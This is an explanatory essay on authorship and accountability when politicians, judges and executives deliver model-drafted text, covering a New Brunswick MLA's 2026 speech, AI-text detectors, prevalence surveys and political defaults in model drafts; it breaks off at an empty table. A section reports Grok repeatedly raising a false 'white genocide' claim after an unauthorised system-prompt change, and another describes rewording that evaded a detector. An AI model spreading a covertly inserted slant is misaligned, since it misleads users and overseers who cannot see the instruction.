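# Authorship and accountability when officials deliver AI-drafted words

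## What does it mean for an official to deliver a model's words?

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in response to a written request. Politicians, judges and company executives now use these models to draft speeches, rulings and public statements, usually without telling the audience. Their positions give their words authority, and people normally assume that the official, or someone working for the official, decided what to say and that a known person will answer for it. Using a model to draft the words casts doubt on both assumptions.

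Audiences can rarely tell that a model was involved. A speech in the Canadian province of New Brunswick is an exception, because the speaker read out parts of the chatbot's replies.

### The Oliver speech

On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature (MLA), spoke for about 34 minutes during a fairly technical debate. The journal of the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick (2026) records debate that day on the second reading of Bill 46, the Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act. The bill proposed an office to represent consumers before the province's energy regulator, help people who buy electricity, gas or petroleum products, and promote "energy literacy".

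Oliver was warning that advocacy offices lead citizens to expect more than the offices have power to deliver. In *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*, Beschizza (2026) quotes him as then announcing "a more natural, flowing version of that section" that would read like a legislative speech and less like a series of short points, before he continued the speech.

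Accounts differ on how often this happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists two passages, at 1:28:21 and 1:34:20 in the Assembly's own recording. Gillham (2026), in *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern*, transcribes a third at 1:41:20, where Oliver said "This section adds roughly" and broke off with "excuse me". This fragment came thirteen minutes after the first remark and 26 seconds before the end of the speech. Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* also counts three passages, but has "ends" where Gillham has "adds". The most likely explanation for the different counts is that some listeners included the fragment and others did not.

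Gillham runs a company that sells an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Every detector has a false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly marks as a model's, so a detector score alone would be weak evidence against any particular speaker. The case against Oliver's script never depended on a score. The script contained the line "here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", which nobody writes for an audience of legislators, and Oliver has since admitted the essential point.

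The clip spread from a New Brunswick forum on Reddit in late July, according to Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026). Daily Hive was still waiting for a comment from Oliver's office on 27 July. On 5 August, CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reported that he had confirmed using AI to prepare the speech. In a statement quoted in *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal blog Lowering the Bar, Oliver wrote that he had "employed AI to help prepare speaking notes" and that "AI prompts were not removed" when the final version was printed.

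That sentence leaves out who failed to remove them. The statement also does not identify the tool or the person who typed the requests, and it leaves open whether an aide or Oliver put the script together and whether he had read it through before he stood up. The source of the "short points" is also unknown. They could have been his own notes or an earlier reply from the same chatbot.

### Models, prompts and defaults

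The stray remarks that Oliver read aloud were a model's replies, although he and much of the press called them prompts. A prompt is the request that a user types to a model. A reply gives some indication of what the user asked for. The first remark looks like the answer to a request to turn points into prose. The second, which offered "a more developed" version, suggests that somebody wanted more of it. The four words "This section adds roughly" are thin evidence, but they could be the start of an estimate of extra length, which would mean that somebody was padding the speech.

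A developer trains a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to answer requests helpfully. The model composes its reply piece by piece from likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce different drafts. It draws on its training, the prompt, and any documents that the user attaches or the system looks up. The model can write a fluent speech that gives an opinion of a bill even if none of these sources contains the official's opinion.

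A model often receives a system prompt along with the user's prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or an employer, and the user usually does not see it. A software company might instruct its model to stay neutral on contested legislation, while a party's caucus office might instruct the same model to follow the party platform. Two legislators who typed the same request into the two versions would get different speeches, and they might not know why.

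Instructions also leave choices open. Suppose an MLA attaches Bill 46 and types only "write a ten-minute speech on this". The request does not settle the stance (for, against or neutral) or the framing, so the draft might present the new office as protection for households or as another layer of bureaucracy. Some choices are omissions, which are harder to spot. Under the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act* (2026), the provincial cabinet appoints the advocate and can revoke the appointment for cause. The nominating committee includes the deputy ministers of energy, justice and finance or their designates. A critic could build a whole speech on whether such an advocate would be independent of the government. The draft might omit this question, and an MLA who had not read the bill would have no reason to notice.

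A drafting default is what a model writes where the request leaves the choice open. Value injection occurs when someone delivers a text containing defaults they did not choose. It can happen by accident or by design, so nobody at the software company needs to have had a view on energy advocates in New Brunswick. Whether it occurs also depends on what people do with the draft. An MLA who notices that the draft opposes the bill, thinks about it and agrees has adopted the stance as her own. If she never notices, she hasn't adopted it, even though the audience hears the same speech.

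### From request to delivery

Whether anyone notices depends on the steps between the prompt and the speech. An official, an aide or a communications officer types the request, perhaps pasting in some background. The model returns a complete draft that no human has yet read.

Somebody is then supposed to edit the draft. An editor who works through it line by line has read it, but one who sends another prompt, such as "make this flow better", gets a new version that nobody has read yet. An editor who asked for one change may check only the paragraph concerned, even though the model may have altered others. A chief of staff, a lawyer or the official then approves the text, sometimes based on a summary that a model may also have written. After that, the official delivers the text by speaking it, signing it or letting an office publish it.

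Someone has to read a speech to deliver it, but a press release, letter or written ruling could in principle go from the model to the public without anyone having read all of it. Reading a speech aloud is still a weak safeguard, because it takes little attention to meaning. Oliver read out two complete remarks from a chatbot before he stopped at a third.

The remarks were still in the script after the text had been copied out of the chat window, edited to whatever extent, and printed, and after most of the speech had been delivered. Either nobody read the final script closely or somebody did and missed them. This does not show that nobody had thought about the argument, since a legislator can settle the points of a speech with care and still neglect the printout.

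### Degrees of assistance

"He used AI" can mean anything from a spelling check to a speech on a subject the official has not considered. These uses differ in how much the official has decided before the model writes.

| What the model does | Example | What the official has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects finished text | A judge pastes in a completed ruling and asks for spelling and grammar fixes | Position, reasoning and wording |
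| Rewrites finished text | A minister asks for a blunt letter in a warmer tone | Position and reasoning |
| Suggests sentences during writing | An executive types "We regret" and accepts the proposed ending | The start of the sentence, and whether to accept the rest |
| Drafts from the official's own points | An MLA lists four objections to a bill and asks for a speech | Position and main arguments |
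| Drafts from a bare topic | An MLA asks for ten minutes on Bill 46 | The topic |

Model-drafted text is text whose wording came mainly from a model, whatever editing followed. The definition covers a speech drafted from points or from a bare topic, but not a ruling in which a model only corrected the commas. It usually covers rewritten text too, even though the argument is the official's, because a change of tone can change the substance. If a model makes a minister's blunt letter warmer by changing "we will repay the affected families" to "we are working to support the affected families", it also removes the commitment to repay them.

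Suggested sentences are a difficult case. The executive approves each one, which seems to give more control than a minister has over a rewritten letter, but the suggestion arrives before the writer has finished the thought. Researchers have therefore looked at whether people who write this way report different opinions afterwards from people who wrote without the assistant, a change known as an attitude shift.

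Oliver's speech probably counts as drafting from points, given the remark about "short points", but only if the points were his own. If the model produced them too, the speech may have started from little more than a topic. Lowering the Bar reports that Megan Mitton, a Green MLA, said she had noticed "lots of examples" of other speeches that sounded machine-written, but her impression cannot establish how common the practice is.

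How much a model helped with a text is also a poor guide to how carefully the official read it. A judge who gave the model only a topic but checked every line of the draft may know the text better than a colleague who accepted a set of grammar corrections with little scrutiny.

### Who is speaking?

In "Footing", an essay in his book *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" conflates several roles. The animator voices the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to them, often in a particular capacity, such as holder of an office. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. When a press secretary reads out a minister's statement, the press secretary is the animator and the minister is the principal, while the author may be someone else.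 Author and principal have been separate people for as long as politicians have employed speechwriters.

Oliver was the animator for all 34 minutes, but the author is harder to name. The model supplied the wording of the stray remarks and presumably of the passages they introduced. Nobody has published the prompts or the drafts, so the division of labour in the rest of the speech is unknown. Goffman's author selects both the sentiments and the words, and an official who uses a model can split these tasks. An official who supplies the points selects the sentiments and leaves the words to the model, but if the official supplies only a topic, the model may select both.

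Oliver was the principal of the argument about Bill 46. He had the floor as an elected member, and he alone in the room was committing himself to the claim that advocacy offices raise false hopes. The remark about a "more natural, flowing version" had no principal. It sounded so strange because it expressed nobody's position on anything before the Assembly. The sentences on either side of it may well have come from the same chat window, but they sounded normal because listeners could attribute them to Oliver.

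Oliver's colleagues reacted to different roles. Glen Savoie, the interim party leader, said Oliver recognised the importance of making sure "it's our voices that are heard on the floor of the legislature". Savoie presumably meant more than speaking aloud, though taken literally his words describe only an animator, which Oliver was. Mitton objected to the authorship, saying members are there to represent people and "use our own brains and thoughts". A defender of Oliver could reply that a legislator's job is to be a good principal, taking positions and answering for them, and that who wrote the words is secondary.

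That defence is reasonable, but it needs an account of what makes someone a principal. On one view, whoever gives the speech, signs the ruling or issues the statement is committed to its contents, read or unread, much as a person who signs a contract without reading it is generally bound by it. On another view, commitment requires endorsement, and nobody can endorse a sentence they have never considered. The second view better describes what goes on in an official's head, but it would reward inattention, since an official could disown any sentence by showing that he had not read it. The first view is therefore the better rule for deciding who must answer for the words. The second still explains what the public loses when an official is answerable for a position he never held.

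The model cannot be the principal. It can supply sentiments and words, but voters cannot remove it from office and opposition members cannot question it in the chamber. If the official is not the principal either, that leaves only the staff who prepared the text, and the public usually does not know who they are.

### Why the office matters

An official's words, including those drafted by a model, have effects that private words mostly lack. Some are legally binding, such as a judge's order that a party pay or hand over a house, and the losing side is entitled to find the reasons in the text. Others bind nobody, but people rely on them. Businesses plan around a minister's explanation of how a department will apply a new rule, and investors buy shares based on an executive's description of a company's prospects. The law also assigns editorial responsibility for some published texts, which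 makes a named person or body legally answerable for the publication.

A speech in a legislature binds no one outside it, but it enters the record. Canadian courts can consult legislative debates for evidence of a statute's purpose, though they give this evidence limited weight. Gillham points out that Hansard, the official transcript of debates, is edited rather than verbatim, so the recording is better evidence of what Oliver said.

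A speech also takes up the legislature's time, which was short in June 2026. According to the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Journal of Assembly* (2026), the day after Oliver spoke, members voted 26 to 17 to allow 42 hours in total for eleven bills, including Bill 46. Oliver voted against the limit. The total included the hours already spent on the bills since 12 May, and so included Oliver's 34 minutes and the chatbot remarks in them. The Speaker announced that the 42 hours had already run out, and Bill 46 passed its remaining stages before the House adjourned at 5.24 that afternoon.

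## How much official text do models draft?

Few model-drafted speeches are as easy to identify as Oliver's was. His colleague Megan Mitton had only an impression that there were others. In June 2025 Elin Jones, who then presided over the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, could also only guess. According to *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026), she told members that she had started a game in her head of working out which speeches AI had generated.

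People are bad at spotting model-written text. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite studies in which human judges were typically right 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers therefore run detectors over published texts or ask officials what they do. Recent estimates range from about 2% to about 26%, largely because they measure different things.

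### How detectors work

A detector learns from examples of human and model writing. Suvanto and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Edinburgh Napier University in Scotland, built one that anyone can inspect. Their human examples were 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, when few people outside specialist circles could use a model. For the model examples, Google's Gemini summarised each text. In a fresh session, Gemini then wrote a full text from the summary, much as it might for an official who supplies a few points, except that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the full texts for half of the English examples.

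The program gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is (m − h)/(m + h), where m is the number of times the word occurs in the model texts and h is the number of times it occurs in the human texts. A word that occurs only in model texts starts at +1, one that occurs only in human texts starts at −1, and one equally common in both starts at 0. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the program's mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and attributes the text to a model if the total is zero or more.

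No single word determines the score, which is positive for text that looks model-written and negative for text that looks human-written. "Constructive" raises the score a lot, but a human-written statement about whaling that contained it still scored −11.8. One model-written sentence scored 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which is more common in human texts, lowered its score to 8.8, and several more substitutions lowered it to 2.9, which still indicated a model. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, it produced much shorter versions that scored about −0.3 and escaped detection.

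On paragraphs it had not seen before, the program correctly classified about 95% of the British ones and 97% of the Swedish ones, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 4.3% respectively. Longer texts are easier to classify because they contain more evidence.

Pangram, the commercial detector behind several of the estimates below, uses AI models, so outsiders cannot trace how it reaches a result in the same way. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), which reposts an analysis by the news site Semafor, gives the company's own false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. Pangram labels a text as AI if it attributes more than 80% of the text to a model.

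### Ministers' statements and Swedish motions

Suvanto and colleagues ran their detector on 4,209 British texts published between January 2021 and 29 April 2026, and on 13,565 Swedish texts from autumn 2021 to 13 April 2026. They scored each text as a whole, which flags it only if the model-like wording outweighs the rest. They also scored paragraphs separately and counted every text with at least one flagged paragraph.

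| UK year | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph | Swedish session | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

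The paragraph count is more prone to false alarms because each paragraph is another chance for one. If the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs, independently of one another, a human-written text of ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one flag. The researchers therefore ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words and those with scores too close to zero.

The Swedish rise is the better supported of the two, since it built up over several sessions and thousands of texts. The British figure for whole texts is less reliable because it seems to rest on very few flagged texts. The published percentages and totals are consistent with seven out of 330 in the first four months of 2026, after one or two in each earlier year.

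The British figures also cover different people from those the universities' announcements suggest. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) describes the texts as "motions", and Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* attributes them to MPs. The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals from members, but the British ones are written statements from Hansard. Government ministers make these statements to put announcements on the record, and civil servants usually draft them. The British result is therefore evidence about government departments and provides almost no information about backbench MPs. The Swedish result is also limited, because the researchers excluded motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were more than half of the total.

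None of the texts disclosed the use of a model, although parliamentary guidelines recommend disclosure. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model" and read every text that contained one. The search would have missed a disclosure published elsewhere, such as on a minister's website.

### Correcting for false positives

The share of flagged texts differs from the share that models helped to write. Let p be the true share, s the detector's sensitivity (the proportion of model-assisted texts it catches) and f its false positive rate. The detection rate d then has two parts, correct flags and false ones:

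d = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives:

p = (d − f)/(s − f)

For the British paragraph count in 2026, d is 15.45%. The 2021 rate of 2.35% is a natural choice for f because almost any flag from that year must be false. If the detector catches everything, so that s is 1, then p = (0.1545 − 0.0235)/(1 − 0.0235), or 13.4%. The 2022 rate of 3.51% is also reasonable because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Using that rate gives 12.4%, so the corrected share is 12% to 13%.

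The detector was trained on unedited drafts from two models, but officials edit drafts and many use other models, so it will miss some AI-drafted text. If it caught 80% of such text, the corrected share would be 16% to 17%.

The share could also be lower, because the formula assumes that the false positive rate stays the same from year to year, and it may have risen. Flags rose by 1.16 percentage points between 2021 and 2022, before models can have had much effect. That was an increase from about 18 texts to 27, which could be chance. If it reflected a real change in how departments write, and the change continued at the same pace, false positives alone would produce rates of 4.7% in 2023, 5.8% in 2024 and 7.0% in 2025. The observed rates were 4.4%, 6.1% and 8.1%, so the steady British rise up to 2025 is weak evidence of model use. The same drift would reach only 8.2% in 2026, which makes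 that year's jump harder to explain without models. Using 8.2% as f, and a sensitivity of 1, gives a corrected share of about 8%. A tenth of ministers' statements, give or take several percentage points, seems a fair estimate for early 2026.

The universities' announcements left these corrections out. Edinburgh Napier University reported that 243 British texts contained AI-assisted content. The yearly rates add up to 243 only if the total includes about 18 flags from 2021, which the researchers treat as errors. Chalmers University of Technology reported that the detector made a single mistake on texts from 2021. That is true for whole texts, but the "almost one in ten" in the same announcement comes from the count of paragraphs, where the detector made more mistakes. The correction lowers the Swedish figure only slightly, from 9.4% to 8.5%.

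### Speeches

In the largest analysis of an American record, *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and all proposed bills since January 2023 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. He found that models had largely written about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of extensions of remarks, which are texts such as congratulations, tributes and editorials that members add to the Record without delivering them. The share of floor speeches almost doubled when he included those that a model had written only in part. The tributes tended to be written entirely by a model or entirely by a human.

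The difference between 3% and 26% matters more than any overall average. Offices seem to have models draft the texts that commit a member to the least. An average also depends on how many tributes the Record contains. House members submit more tributes than senators, and Decker also found more AI use in the House.

Decker also had Anthropic's model Claude rate the ideology of each text on five scales, including economic policy and partisanship, and compared the ratings of human and AI text within each party. The AI text scored as more socially progressive, but he found no sign that AI had changed substantive legislation. Once he accounted for their earlier output, members who used AI did not propose more bills.

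Decker later corrected one of his results. He had used Congress's quarterly pay records to follow staff between offices, and reported that they took their AI habits with them. He then found that he had failed to remove the general upward trend in AI use. When use is growing everywhere, an office tends to use more AI after any new hire than before. After fixing this, he found "no evidence that staffers bring their AI usage with them", but the old claim is still in the post's introduction.

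Decker relied on Pangram's reputation for accuracy, and the company gave him a substantial amount of free detection. His data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they include no earlier text on which any flag would be false. Allen's smaller test of the Senedd compared 300 extracts from before ChatGPT with 300 from afterwards, matched for length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the older extracts and 43 of the newer ones, wholly or in part. It flagged 1% of extracts from 2024–25, 15% from early 2026 and 27% from after the 2026 election, including some ministers' prepared responses. Allen did not choose the extracts to represent all debate, and Pangram could test only contributions in English, so 27% is not an estimate for the Senedd as a whole. The absence of flags in the 300 older extracts is more useful, because it makes a false positive rate above about 1% unlikely for speeches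 of this kind, although it cannot confirm the company's figure of one in 10,000.

The Economist published the broadest comparison on 23 September 2026. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (his name for AI), reports its estimate that a fifth of the words spoken in Canada's House of Commons came from AI, with a similar share in Australia. The share was about a tenth in Britain's House of Commons and higher in the House of Lords. *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (Jutarnji list, 2026), a Croatian version of The Economist's article, also gives a tenth for Westminster and lists Pangram among its keywords, so The Economist probably used that detector. A share of words gives a long scripted speech more weight than a brief interjection, so it cannot be compared with Decker's share of speeches.

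Smith, who covers Canada's parliament, thought a fifth was high. Canadian MPs recite talking points from their leaders' offices, and backbenchers can read out speeches by civil servants on some bills. He suspected that a detector might misclassify this rote material as written by a model. The suspicion is reasonable, and running the same detector over Canadian debates from before 2022 would test it. If the false positive rate there is close to the Welsh one, false positives could account for only a small part of the fifth. Still, Smith was not very surprised by the figure, since members who already read scripts by other people would hardly notice if those people started using a model.

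### Indirect signs

The best-known British evidence is much weaker. The online magazine Pimlico Journal counted phrases in Commons speeches, and DESIblitz reported that it found a surge in "I rise to speak" and "I rise today" since 2022. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons*, the count covered 2007 to 2025 and also showed large increases in words such as "underscores" and "streamline". The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat cited the count in the chamber and said that "this place has become absurd".

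MPs were using phrases about standing up to speak long before ChatGPT. An increase in such a phrase after 2022 is what one would expect if models were writing speeches, but other things changed too. The election of July 2024 brought in more than 300 new MPs, who learn how to begin a speech by listening to colleagues. People may also pick up a model's favourite words from reading its output. Word lists can also miss model-drafted speeches, because developers keep changing their models and the lists go out of date. Suvanto and colleagues' detector avoids some of these problems because it combines thousands of features and was tested on texts from known sources. Nobody has measured a false positive rate for the phrase count, so it can't be corrected for false positives.

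The volume of text is another indirect sign of AI drafting. The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions from British MPs and peers doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that Commons clerks blamed AI. The clerks may well be right, but the comparison overstates the growth because the 2024 election closed Parliament for several weeks, during which nobody could table a question.

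People with direct knowledge of AI drafting in government occasionally talk about it. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, quotes an unnamed British official involved in bringing AI into government, and reports that a model's text has entered an act of parliament. One instance shows that AI drafting happens at the most formal level of official writing, but it doesn't help estimate how common it is.

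### Judges

The most useful figures for judges come from surveys. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active American federal judges in the courts covered by their survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, which was run from Northwestern University. The survey was open for most of December 2025, and 112 judges responded.

More than 60% of the judges surveyed had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Most of this use had nothing to do with drafting, so headlines about the 60% can mislead. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30%, and judges preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about purposes, two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Three used it to edit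 such documents, and eight used it to draft letters, emails and other texts outside the case file.

Two judges are too few for a precise estimate, and with a sample of this size the true share could be as high as about 6%. The survey also depended on what judges were willing to report and what they counted as AI. Fifteen said they did not use AI in their work after naming tools they did use.

The larger gap concerns law clerks, who write many first drafts in American courts. The judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, with 39.8% saying staff used it for legal research. Some said they did not know what their clerks did. A third permitted or encouraged AI use in chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. The 1.8% is therefore best read as the share of judges who say they draft filed documents with AI themselves.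 The share of rulings that contain a model's wording could be much higher, and a survey of judges cannot measure it. The results also do not extend to state courts, where most American judges sit.

### Companies

Evidence on companies is older and less direct. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), estimated that models accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. They compared the word frequencies in a whole batch of releases with those typical of human and model writing, then calculated which mix of the two fitted best. This method suits a question about prevalence because it doesn't require classifying any single release as human or model writing.

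The estimate is two years old, and the share has probably risen since. It also combines routine announcements by communications staff with any text a chief executive might have written or closely approved, so it is not a figure for executives alone.

Executives and politicians write some newspaper columns, so these offer a more recent but looser comparison. In the Semafor analysis that beSpacific reposted in August 2026, Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers as at least 80% AI, and found some AI text in another 40. Newspaper editors choose and rework the columns they print, whereas a company can publish text on its own website without that step.

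### What a result proves about one person

A detector that is good enough to estimate prevalence may still be a poor basis for an accusation. Suppose the paragraph test flags a statement that a named British minister made in 2026. With a corrected share of 12% to 13%, between 13% and 20% of that year's flagged statements contain no model text. The same flag on a statement from 2021 would almost certainly be false, even if the wording were identical. This is because the chance that a flag is correct depends on how many ministers' offices were using models at the time, which is evidence about other people rather than the minister in question.

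Pangram's flags are probably stronger evidence, but its error rate is uncertain. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 unaided speeches, a legislator who doesn't use AI would be very unlikely to get even one flag. If the rate is 1%, which Allen's test cannot rule out, a legislator who gave 200 unaided speeches would get two flags on average, and a newspaper that checked a whole parliament would find many legislators who had been wrongly flagged.

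Several flags against the same person are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as multiplying the odds of error would suggest. A person's speeches share a style, so a style that causes one false flag may cause more. One MP whom The Economist flagged made roughly this defence. Allen quotes him denying that he used AI but admitting to a running joke with his assistant that "his writing style often uses some of the AI-generated tropes", where "his" might mean either man. Allen found this wildly unconvincing. The defence can be tested by running the detector on the same writer's work from before and after ChatGPT's release. If it flags only the later work, a lifelong style that resembles AI text is no longer a good explanation. A recently elected MP or a young assistant may have no earlier writing to test.

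Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-drafted, the result is evidence only about the wording. It doesn't show who typed the prompt, whether the official supplied the argument, or whether anyone read the draft carefully. In Goffman's terms, it is evidence about the author but not the principal. A text could receive the same score whether the minister dictated every point or didn't see it until it was published.

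A low detector score does not prove that a person wrote the text either, since editing or a request to sound more human can hide a model's part in it. Prompts, dated drafts or an admission like Oliver's are much better evidence of who did what, and a high score is a good reason to ask for them.

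## What values come with a model's default draft?

The positions in a model-drafted statement depend partly on the model's drafting defaults, which matter most when the request is very short.

### An aviation tax in 300 words

Suppose someone in a transport minister's office gives a model only the prompt "write 300 words on an aviation tax". The government might be about to introduce the tax, or it might have promised to block one. The model writes the 300 words without any information about which is true.

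A model first has to select what kind of text to write, and that choice can bring a stance with it. Press releases usually announce things, so a draft press release about a tax will probably announce the tax. An encyclopedia-style explainer is more likely to present both sides.

The draft also has to frame the tax, and the framing can favour one side even if the draft states no conclusion. The tax could be described as a climate measure, a source of revenue or a charge on family holidays, and each description makes different facts relevant. Readers told that it is a climate measure will want to know how much it would cut emissions, while readers told that it is a charge on holidays will want to know what a family of four would pay.

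The draft has room for perhaps four arguments and will leave out the rest. The candidates include emissions, revenue, larger bills for frequent flyers, jobs at regional airports, towns without a railway, and passengers who would drive across a border for a cheaper flight. The first argument will probably supply the headline, and one that appears in the last paragraph after "critics argue" will look like an afterthought.

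Hedging can matter more for an official than for other users. A draft in favour of the tax might include the line "careful design will be needed to protect rural communities". This would be padding in a student's essay, but it may sound like a promise of an exemption when a minister says it. The model might also produce a balanced overview of a contested tax instead of taking a side, and an office in a hurry might publish it even though the minister already had a position.

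### Where defaults come from

Some defaults come from the training data. If most writing about aviation taxes treats them as climate policy, a model trained on it will tend to do the same. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found a possible sign of this in *IssueBench*, which compared eight models' writing on 212 political issues. The models differed most on two issues in Chinese politics. Qwen, the only one developed primarily in China, often wrote neutrally about Chinese internet restrictions, while the others leaned negative.

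Later training adds more defaults. Developers show people alternative answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. If raters prefer a warm tone or a balanced ending, the model will produce more of both, even when a minister wants neither. A political slant can also arise when nobody rewards a political view. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Fulay and colleagues, who found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left.

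Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the company's model, Claude, for answers that fit a list of character traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

Anthropic repeats its guidance on political balance in the system prompt for its own platforms. Customers who build products on Claude can give it other values, within the company's usage policy. A ministry that buys a drafting tool from a software firm may well be using such a product, and Anthropic's published principles may be a poor guide to the tool's drafts.

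Outsiders can rarely tell which stage produced a default. All the models that Röttger and colleagues compared with American voters wrote overwhelmingly in favour of legalising same-sex marriage. The cause may be a general instruction with no partisan aim, such as OpenAI's "encourage fairness and kindness", but the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

### Accident, policy and tampering

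A slant can be unintended, such as one inherited from training data, and officials can discover it only by testing the model or reading its drafts closely. A developer's published policy is deliberate, but officials can read it and choose another product. Covert alteration is the worst case for accountability because someone has chosen the slant and the people using the model cannot know about it.

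The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one trigger was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. xAI said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic.

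xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised extra checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, and that it had now published Grok's system prompts. This account comes from xAI itself.

People noticed within hours because the instruction was so crude. An instruction to mention the cost to families first whenever a user asks about aviation taxes would produce ordinary-looking drafts, and a press officer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect anything. Publishing the system prompt helps if the published version is the one in use.

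A developer can also get a slant it did not intend from an instruction it authorised and published in good faith. In July 2025, xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt after another run of toxic output. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

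### How IssueBench measures a default

Many earlier studies gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires. The answers are easy to score, but they often differ from the positions the same models take in longer texts, and few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues therefore built IssueBench from prompts that people had written for chatbots.

The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of chatbot conversations and drew 212 political issues from them. Annotators then made 3,916 templates by replacing the subject of real requests for writing help with a blank, keeping even spelling mistakes such as "poeem". Each issue went into each template in a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), for a total of 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers ran the test on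 a sample of 1,000 templates.

Another model sorted the replies into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. A model has a clear default on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral version fall into one category. Using many templates matters because one essay in favour of an aviation tax could be chance, but 600 out of 1,000 would show a tendency.

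All eight models, which date from November 2024 or earlier, had a clear default on more than 70% of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a clear default on 180 of the 212 issues and took a side on 111 of those. Some of these positions are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

The researchers had answers on 20 issues from American users of a voting website. On 17 of them, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 away from Republicans. The voters were volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss for these issues.

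Stating a position in the prompt did not fully remove the model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini usually argued the side it was given, but on 77 issues most of its replies to the positive version of the prompt also mentioned drawbacks. The more often its default drafts on an issue were wholly favourable, the less often it wrote wholly negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65). A minister who disagrees with the model's default may therefore get a more heavily qualified speech than one who shares it.

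### Six models before the Swedish election

The study closest to official drafting is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which adapted IssueBench to 107 Swedish policy propositions, such as "an aviation tax should be introduced". The researchers took 97 from questionnaires that match voters with parties and added ten themselves. Their 77 templates covered speeches, press releases and policy briefs, among other formats.

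The study collected 148,302 responses from six models between 30 July and 12 August, using three versions of each prompt. About 1% of the responses were blank. The table covers the neutral prompts. Its middle columns count the propositions on which at least half of a model's replies fell into one category, and its last two columns give the model's average distance from Sweden's two largest traditional governing parties.

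| Model | Clear default in favour | Clear default neutral | No clear default | Distance from Social Democrats (centre-left) | Distance from Moderates (centre-right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
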